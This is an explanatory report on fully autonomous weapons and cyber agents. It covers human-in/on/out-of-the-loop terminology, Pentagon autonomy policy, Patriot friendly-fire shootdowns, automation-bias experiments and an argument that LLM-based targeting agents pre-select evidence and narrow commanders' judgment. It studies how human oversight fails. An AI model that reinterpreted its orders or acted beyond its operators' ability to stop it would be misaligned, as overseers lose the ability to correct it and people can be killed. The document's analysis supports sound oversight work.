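# Fully autonomous systems with no human in the loop: what is known and unknown about their consequences in weapons and cyber operations

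## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

A fully autonomous system, in the military sense, is a machine or program that chooses and carries out consequential actions after a person has switched it on, without anyone approving those actions or being able to stop them in time. The term covers weapons that find and attack their own targets, and software that attacks or defends computer networks. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, yet governments, soldiers and campaigners still disagree about which machines the term fits. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, shows why the wording matters with the example of a dispute that February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

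The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that military writers use as a model of combat. *Hyperwar*, an older think-tank post from the American Security Project, sorts weapons by three such positions. The Phalanx, a ship's air-defence gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can illustrate all three. It is a large Gatling gun with its own radar, and it shoots at missiles and aircraft that get close to the ship.

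With a human in the loop, a ship's radar picks up an incoming object, and the gun fires only if an operator looks at the display and approves the shot. When more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch the gun to automatic. It then picks out targets, ranks them and fires by itself while the operator watches, ready to stop it. This is a human on the loop, or supervised autonomy. The human is out of the loop if nobody is at the console, or if the attack is so fast that the gun finishes firing before the operator could react. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers a kilometre in three seconds.

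The same three arrangements apply to software that defends a network. Suppose a hospital's monitoring program detects a server sending large files to an unknown address at three in the morning. With an analyst in the loop, the program drafts an order to disconnect the server and waits for the analyst to approve it. With an analyst on the loop, the program disconnects the server at once and raises an alert, and the analyst can halt the action or reconnect the server. With the analyst out of the loop, the program disconnects the server, cancels passwords and shuts down every other machine with the same traffic pattern before the analyst has finished reading the first alert.

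The two cases differ in whether the action can be undone and in how many actions there are to approve. A fired shell cannot be recalled, whereas the analyst can usually reconnect a server, though a ward may have gone without its records in the meantime. The gun has one obvious action to approve. An autonomous cyber agent, meaning AI software that plans and carries out a chain of actions in computer networks without step-by-step direction, may take hundreds of small ones, and a person who approved the first has not really approved those that follow.

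### The Pentagon's categories

The best-known official definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. An engagement is one use of force against one target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

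Just Security matches "semi-autonomous" roughly to "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" most closely to "on the loop", which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons without a supervisor. The terms match only loosely, and a lot of confusion comes from the Pentagon's practice of counting supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. By its definition, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system even with a sailor at the stop switch. So when an official says the Navy has used autonomous weapons safely for decades, and a campaigner demands a ban on fully autonomous weapons, they are probably talking about different machines.

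Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by the think-tank analyst Gregory Allen, explains that autonomy in any other function is irrelevant to the classification. A hypersonic missile, for example, does not become an autonomous weapon by using AI to adjust its flight. Machine learning is not required either, since conventional software is enough for some autonomous weapons.

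The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is thin. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", while a semi-autonomous weapon may identify "potential" targets. A machine can therefore label every vehicle on the screen and recommend an order of attack, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as a person picks the target from those candidates. The definition doesn't specify how much thought the person must give to that choice.

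That gap will probably matter more as software moves into the planning before a shot. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Just Security also points to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. It is unclear where such agents belong in the Pentagon's scheme, because its definitions apply to weapons, and a program that is not a weapon may choose the targets.

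The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so its categories do not cover network software. A human can be in, on or out of the loop of the hospital program, but the directive has no category for a military program of the same kind. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

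### Why the labels blur

A person may choose a category of target and leave the choice of the actual target to the machine. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. In its autonomous mode, according to CSIS, it circles for up to nine hours until it detects radar emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and then it homes in on the source. People decide where to send it and which radars to put in the library, but no one chooses the particular radar it hits. Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which of these decisions the phrase refers to.

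The Pentagon's revised 2023 directive uses the term "specific target group" to determine how much a weapon may do while still counting as semi-autonomous. It defines the term as a discrete group of potential targets, such as one particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". A weapon that searches for any radar of a given kind is therefore autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, considers this definition the most significant clarification in the revised directive, given the term's role and the considerable confusion it had caused (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

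Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify under the definition. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a specific formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The swarm looks semi-autonomous at launch because the operator has selected a specific target group. Before the drones arrive, the tanks scatter for cover. Just Security finds it uncertain whether the drones may then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the area where the brigade sent them, and suggests that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would answer for an unlawful strike on something else.

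The glossary settles more of this question than the article suggests. If the drones have kept every tank in view since launch, even as the tanks scattered, each target is still a vehicle that the operator picked, and there is a decent case that the swarm remains semi-autonomous. If they arrive without an unbroken track, they can only look for objects that match a tank, and the Pentagon classes a search for a type of target inside a boundary as autonomous. The practical difference is large, because a tank crossing open country at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes. The tanks could then be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres, which could also contain tanks from other units and tanks whose crews are trying to surrender.

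There is still one good argument for calling the drones semi-autonomous. The directive counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the sensor, when it switches on, has only the selected targets in view. A small search area and a short flight might meet that condition for the drones. But the directive sets no minimum probability, and the condition is much harder to meet when the target formation is scattered. A weapon's classification can therefore change in mid-flight, with no change to its software, if the enemy vehicles spread out.

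The same machine can also be labelled differently depending on the rules it runs under. The US company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator on the loop, Just Security reports, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. This policy makes the drone semi-autonomous, although it could plausibly count as autonomous based on its capacity. Larger systems such as the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile defence also have modes with varying levels of autonomy, as Scharre notes.

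The Pentagon's definitions mix capacity and policy. They define an autonomous weapon by whether it "can" select and engage targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by how someone intends it to work. A drone that can select targets but is under a standing order not to use that ability seems to meet both definitions. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this overlap by requiring weapons with both modes to go through the approval process for autonomous weapons, but this doesn't apply if nobody intends the weapon to function autonomously. The distinction is even harder for outsiders to draw, because a foreign engineer who took the drone apart would learn what it can do but not what its owner permits, which the owner can change quickly.

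Human supervision can also depend on a radio link. The Phalanx operator is on the same ship as the gun, but a drone's operator may be far away, and once jamming cuts the link, that person can neither watch the drone nor stop it. What the drone does next depends on its design. It can break off, finish an attack on a target the operator has already picked, or keep picking targets itself. In the last case, the operator has gone from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone ordering the change.

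The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select and engage new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version omits that sentence but keeps a broader requirement that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or get further input from an operator. The deletion may also matter less than it first appears because a weapon that chose new targets after losing contact would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

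Supervised weapons are more exposed to a lost link. Under the 2012 policy, a supervised defensive weapon could skip the special senior review only if it was in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 revision removed that condition, as Scharre points out, so the supervisor may now be elsewhere and depend on a network. The label "operator-supervised" describes the weapon's design, so the weapon keeps it even when the link is down.

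### The dispute over loop language

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including senior American officers, believe it does. CSIS quotes 2021 statements by two of them, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, and General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. Pelini said that the military had no authority "to have a human out of the loop". No Pentagon policy contains that rule, and defensive systems of the kind Pelini worked on were exempt from the extra review that other autonomous weapons need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

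US policy requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about its use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials first, but the policy does not ban them. Practice may have been stricter than the policy. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

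Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes from this confusion that it may be time to stop talking about humans in, on or out of the loop for autonomous weapons. Talk of a loop implies that a person continuously oversees each weapon, but many ordinary weapons have never worked that way. A next-generation air-to-air missile, for example, might be used where nobody can communicate with it. A commander would authorise the use of force and an operator would launch the missile. The missile would then switch on its seeker, and a computer-vision program would find a target without anyone being able to overrule it. Horowitz argues that accountable people have made the same decisions in this case as with today's radar-guided missiles, and that the difference is a smarter seeker.

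People also use "the loop" for different things. One official means a single shot, and another means the whole mission, which somebody always authorises. Horowitz wants officials to speak of human judgment and responsibility instead. He argues that the confusion makes the armed forces hold back from weapons they will need where communications are unreliable, because they are following a rule that doesn't exist. He argues as an insider, since the office where he worked rewrote the directive, but the factual part of his argument is correct, and his complaint about shots and missions is fair.

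Still, replacing loop language with "human judgment" loses a distinction. Human judgment, as Horowitz uses the term, can happen entirely before launch, so it covers both a gun with a sailor at the stop switch and a missile that nobody can recall. Loop language separates these cases because it draws attention to the moment when the last person loses the power to change the outcome. That moment matters if the weapon malfunctions, a crew surrenders or a ceasefire begins while the weapon is in the air.

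Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly objects that the 2023 directive deleted several references to "control" while leaving unclear what level of judgment is "appropriate" and who determines it. One of its examples is weaker than it sounds, because although the Pentagon deleted a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, the new text still calls for safeguards against unauthorised parties interfering with one. The organisation defends the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of preventing harm. It wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control, the standard many states and campaigners favour, under which people keep real influence over each use of force.

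The objection that "appropriate" is vague is stronger. Just Security reports that in 2016 US diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. That flexibility is reasonable in military advice, but a rule this vague gives an outsider very little to check. "Meaningful human control" has the same weakness, since its supporters have not agreed on what it means either. American officials have opposed the phrase because, in Horowitz's words, it implies "an unrealistic level of human supervision" that many existing precision-guided weapons would fail to meet.

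Horowitz would keep the phrase "in the loop" in only one case. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz finds this wording awkward but arguably justified, given how destructive the weapons are. His exception is hard to reconcile with the view that the phrase only confuses people. It seems clear enough when the speaker names the specific action, such as approving a launch, stopping a burst of fire or disconnecting a server.

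### Technical, strategic and policy uncertainty

Even if everyone agreed on what to call the drones that hunt the scattered tanks, most questions a commander or legislator would have about them would still be unanswered.

Some of the uncertainty is technical and concerns how the system will behave. The drones may have learned to recognise tanks from clear summer images and now have to find them under snow, smoke and camouflage nets. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was trained and tested. Strategic uncertainty is about how opponents will react. These crews scattered, but the next ones may set out decoys or jam the link, or their commanders may launch their own autonomous weapons early for fear of losing them on the ground. Policy uncertainty is about what the rules allow and who answers for the result, as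 when the commander approved a strike on a formation and the drones hit something else.

Evidence that reduces one of these uncertainties does little to reduce the others. A government can end a policy uncertainty by writing a rule, even a bad one, but the rule will not improve what its drones can detect. Good test results reduce technical uncertainty, but they don't show how an enemy will respond after seeing the weapon in use. Supporters of autonomy tend to infer from reliable performance on a test range that a weapon will be safe in war, while critics tend to infer from unsettled questions of liability that it cannot work. The Department of Defense tries to address part of this problem by requiring weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement is sensible, but testers can only try the countermeasures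 they have thought of.

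## How much control does a supervising human have?

Testers cannot foresee everything a weapon will encounter, so armed forces often count on a person to stop it when something goes wrong. How much they lose by removing that person depends on how much the person could have done. A supervisor can stop the weapon only if they notice a problem, understand it, decide to intervene and have a working link to the weapon, all before its action becomes irreversible.

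Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The sailor beside a Phalanx has an excellent link to it but may have only a few seconds to intervene. The operator of a distant drone may see that it is diving on an ambulance but have lost the link needed to stop it.

The outcome also depends on what the machine does if the supervisor does nothing. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. Hawley (2017) describes both in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A distracted operator may therefore let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic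 mode lets the system fire at whatever its software has classified as hostile.

### What a faster stop is worth

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the supervisor's speed matters. If a weapon engages targets at a steady rate and a fixed share of its engagements are wrong, then

expected wrong engagements before a stop = engagement rate × share of errors × time to stop.

The time a supervisor needs to stop a weapon includes noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding to intervene and sending the order. Suppose a weapon makes 2 engagements a minute and 5% of them are wrong. If stopping it takes 3 minutes, it makes 0.3 wrong engagements on average in that time. If nobody can stop it for 30 minutes, it makes 3. The supervisor who can stop it in 3 minutes therefore prevents 90% of those errors, even though the software's error rate is unchanged.

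Ammunition limits the total number of wrong engagements. At this rate, a launcher with 20 missiles would be empty after 10 minutes, so the average could not exceed 1 wrong engagement however long the supervisor was away. A launcher with six missiles would be empty after 3 minutes, so a supervisor who needed 3 minutes to stop it would be too late to prevent any of the launches.

The average also doesn't show whether errors are unrelated or share a cause, such as a faulty software update or a kind of camouflage the software has never encountered. The table compares these two extremes, with the same 5% error share in both.

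| Time to stop | Engagements | Average number wrong | If errors are unrelated | If all errors share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6 | 0.3 | 26% chance of at least one error | 5% chance that all 6 are wrong |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 3 | 95% chance of at least one error | 5% chance that all 60 are wrong |

When a weapon's mistakes share a cause, most missions have none, but a few have disastrously many. A supervisor helps most in such cases, because a run of mistakes is easier to notice than a single one and stopping the weapon prevents the rest.

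How fast a system acts can matter more than whether a human supervises it. If a network program acts on 200 machines a minute and wrongly disconnects 5% of them, it will have made 30 mistakes by the time a supervisor stops it after 3 minutes. That is ten times as many as the unsupervised weapon makes in half an hour, although an analyst can probably reverse most of the disconnections.

The formula leaves out the danger of stopping the system, which is high if real missiles are on the way. It also includes only the supervisor's ability to shut the system off, but a person who checks each shot could block some of the wrong ones. Blocking half of them would halve the total. Experiments are needed to measure how many wrong shots people catch, and how quickly.

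### What happens to people who watch machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. A person may act on wrong advice, or may fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, and aversion to AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was correct. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias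 was worst among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among the best informed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines 702 of these participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. It counts only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18% of the time.

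The seriousness of war may not keep supervisors sceptical of AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, but *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found signs of the opposite. Participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide, yet they tended to defer more to incorrect AI advice, although this increase in deference was only a trend.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, improving the software will reduce errors but also make the supervisor less likely to catch those that remain.

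A second difficulty is the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An operator who only monitors a system gradually loses situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Experimenters study this by making automation fail on purpose. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* did so with thirty people in simulations at several levels of automation. In an experiment with navigation software, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the software failed, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

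Hawley adds that operators lose manual skills they don't use, and that nobody stays alert for long when nothing happens. In the model, these problems lengthen the time it takes to stop the system, while automation bias reduces the share of wrong shots that a supervisor catches.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The standard wartime example of these problems comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The batteries were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

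The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, within their rules, and killed both airmen.

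The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification check. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the British board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The crew could decide whether to fire, but had very little with which to judge whether the symbol on the screen was right.

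Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

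The safeguard failed because the director either did not know or had forgotten what mode the batteries were in, so an order meant to keep the decision open was in practice an order to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considers this a judgment made with hindsight. More people would not necessarily have helped. According to a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming missile. They were probably relying on much the same radar data, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

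The crews were following their training, and the Defense Science Board blamed what happened partly on a mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and operators had learned to trust the software. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, over 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. With some 60 Patriot units operating, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to show up.

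*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army drilled crews in routines and gave key posts to inexperienced people. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what designers, trainers and commanders had prepared them to do. He reports that 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Because there were so few engagements, spread over a month, a quick off switch would have changed little, and saving the aircraft would have required someone to recognise each mistake in time.

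The Patriot cases do not show that people do better by themselves. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy jets and hit one. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the investigation found the captain had "low situational awareness". The Navy also blamed poor joint training and a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough.

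Friendly fire has continued in 2026, but the newest cases so far provide little evidence about automation. When Kuwaiti forces downed three US F-15s in March, early accounts disagreed over whether a Patriot or a fighter had fired, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026). *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) describes the loss of an F-16 to another American aircraft on 4 December. The military is still investigating that loss.

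### When software chooses the evidence

The Tornado's crew died because another crew trusted one symbol on a screen. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues that newer AI could put commanders in a similar position for whole operations. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Her concern is agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent takes an instruction in plain language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, and repeats this until it meets the goal. Her main example is data fusion, which merges drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture for a commander.

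She identifies four features that make these agents useful. They have initiative, so they can send another drone to look at something without asking anyone. They interpret messy evidence, for instance by reconciling a drone feed that shows four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy. They turn a broad order into sub-goals and change the priorities as events unfold. They also keep a memory of past events, so if the shade of trees once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, an agent might accept a lower level of confidence in similar conditions.

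Each feature also takes a choice away from people. By the time a commander sees a proposed target, the agent has interpreted the order, selected the evidence and decided how much certainty is enough. Davidovic proposes a modest minimum for human judgment, that its content must help explain why an outcome occurred. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left the suspect's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission mostly explains the mistake.

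Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that designers and testers have already exercised human judgment. She replies that an agent which reinterprets its orders and learns from events is too far removed from what its designers and testers intended. The second is that people could monitor the agent in real time. She replies that only another AI tool could keep up, and people would then be supervising the monitor instead of the targeting. The third is that a human still makes the final decision, and she uses the prosecutor to answer it.

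This is a philosophical argument without experiments, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such systems. The prosecutor comparison is persuasive up to a point, but a good prosecutor can ask for the full file and question the officer, and a commander who can open the original drone video is in a much better position than one who sees only a summary. Human intelligence staffs also choose what commanders see, and few people would conclude that commanders have never exercised real judgment. The argument holds only if agents are harder to question than a staff, or too fast to question. Both seem likely for large volumes of data, but they depend on design and workload and will vary between headquarters.

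The Patriot crews had a milder version of the same problem, although their system used no language model. Investigators could later identify the fixed criteria that led the system to misclassify a Tornado jet as a missile. By contrast, an agent whose memory keeps changing might treat two apparently identical vehicles differently, and an observer could not easily tell whether it had made a mistake or was acting on additional information.

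How carefully humans review targets before approving them in practice is disputed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats the claim that officers approved AI-generated targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. They say its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the officers did more than rubber-stamp a machine's choices, but much of the human judgment went into setting a general threshold before anyone considered a particular person.

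### Can training, design or a slower tempo restore control?

Training has the best evidence behind it. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who receive instruction in both military decisions and AI. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. The study cannot prove that training made the difference, partly because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, although the estimate adjusts for this. They were also not under attack during the test, as they could be in combat.

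More importantly for Davidovic's argument, these figures come only from rounds in which people could verify the advice themselves. In the harder rounds, where one of the aircraft's features was hidden, the researchers could not test for bias in the same way. The result therefore supports training for supervisors who can compare the machine's answer with the original evidence, but it provides little evidence about those who see only what an agent has selected.

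The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is generally sensible, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supervisor with this habit might be slow to doubt a well-tested weapon in conditions its testers had missed. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this count appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

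The Army's experience with Patriot is less encouraging about training. After 2003, the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to query its classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that crew members moved on before they became fully proficient.

Interface design can help if it makes people check the AI's recommendations, but simply adding an explanation may not. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the answer and the AI's confidence. A more promising design would put the original video next to the recommendation and show what the software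 had discarded. Davidovic recommends guardrails that a language model cannot reinterpret. Designers can also make a system safer by restricting what the supervisor may do, but *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a delivery drone, points out that such restrictions may undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer.

If the Patriot crew had waited, they would probably not have shot down the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft, since its flight path was changing. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but Hawley considers the rule impractical against ballistic missiles,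 which often leave too little time to ask, and he thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war.

Slowing down also gives up much of what armed forces gain from targeting software. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in one US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed over two thousand. Some of the work saved was routine, but some of the people no longer needed may have been ones who would have looked at the evidence. Slowing the tempo is a realistic way to keep control when commanders have time for another look, as with many planned strikes, but not against a salvo of missiles.

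### A difference of degree, up to a point

The difference between supervised and full autonomy is one of degree when measured by how long a human takes to stop the system. A supervisor who needs 3 minutes to stop a weapon can prevent most of the firing if it would otherwise last half an hour, but none of it if the weapon finishes in 2 minutes. Supervisors have more control when they have a reliable link to the system and evidence that does not come from its own software, and more still when the action can be undone. Without these conditions, a human who is formally "on the loop" may be no more able to stop the next shot than one who is "out of the loop".

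Supervision gives a human no control over an attack if nobody can intervene before the harm is complete. People then influence the outcome only through the weapon, place and time they choose when they activate the system. If there is still time to intervene, better training, more staff or an extra radio can improve the odds of success. The same weapon may allow intervention in one situation but not in another. A Phalanx operator may be unable to stop the gun from firing at a fast missile but can still switch it off before a friendly helicopter arrives.

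Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". That is fair for the minute in which the crew has to judge a target, but the organisation around the crew has more control than this suggests. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby, and after the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the authority to fire. The standby order was too badly designed to save the F/A-18's pilot, and the Air Force acted only after all three airmen had died, but both measures were possible because the batteries could still receive orders. Neither the operator nor the organisation can control a drone that has lost its link or a missile that cannot be recalled.

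## Why do militaries remove the human, and what has happened when they did?

Drones usually lose their radio link through an accident or enemy jamming, but some armed forces now build drones without one, so nobody can redirect them or call them off after launch. These forces have practical reasons for this, and a handful of cases since the 1990s give some idea of the results.

### The military case

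The most urgent reason is jamming. An operator steers a typical attack drone by radio, sending commands and receiving video. An enemy can drown out those signals, or detect them and learn that a drone is coming. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes cheap jammers as one of Ukraine's main equalisers in the war with Russia, because they stop expendable drones without expensive interceptors. Jammers don't work on a drone that carries no antenna, so the defenders have to shoot it down.

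Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself, but a weaker reason to let it pick the target. Until recently, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision at scale only for the final approach, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and the software stays locked on to it even if the signal drops.

A drone can also trail a thin glass fibre that carries the video and commands. The operator keeps full control, and there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Euromaidan Press reports that such drones are already flying around Kharkiv and that Russia is testing a larger, longer-range version. But the fibre can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. So jamming makes full autonomy necessary only where a fibre is impractical and the operator cannot see the target before the link drops.

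Speed is the oldest reason for removing the human, and it explains the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot. It applies mainly to defence. A drone that crosses the front line to look for trucks rarely has to act within seconds, so supporters of making it fully autonomous need other arguments.

One reason militaries remove the human is a shortage of people. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that such weapons could help fill gaps in front-line staffing and go where commanders would not risk sending soldiers. An army can also afford to lose them if they are cheap. Blanchard also has serious concerns about these weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030,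 a figure that appears to include civilian work.

The shortage is worst with swarms, since one person cannot steer dozens of drones at once. Approving their attacks one by one is also slow. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 11 minutes to approve all 64 attacks, while an attacking drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover 32 kilometres. Approving the whole group at once would be faster, but the person would then know very little about any one target.

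An army that cuts the link also loses the video, so it cannot see what the drone hit, call off a bad attack or easily find out why one failed. Supporters can reply that the drone should often be compared with an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either and which cannot recognise what it is about to hit. If software can tell a truck from a bus most of the time, replacing some shells with autonomous drones might spare civilians. This is a serious argument, but it is strongest for a drone that searches a small area. A drone that searches several square kilometres can hit the wrong thing far from anywhere a person has looked.

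### From the Harpy to the V2U

The Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is the least disputed case. People choose the area, and the weapon picks which radar to attack within it. Militaries want this because radar crews can protect themselves by switching off, and a weapon that circles for hours can wait for them to switch on again. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, markets it as autonomous, so the only dispute is over how much that autonomy matters. A radar signal is a more specific way to identify a target than a camera image of a vehicle or a person, and few civilians operate military air-defence radars. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna. The Harpy's long service shows that armed forces will accept such a weapon, but little is public about what individual strikes have hit, so the public record doesn't show how often it goes wrong.

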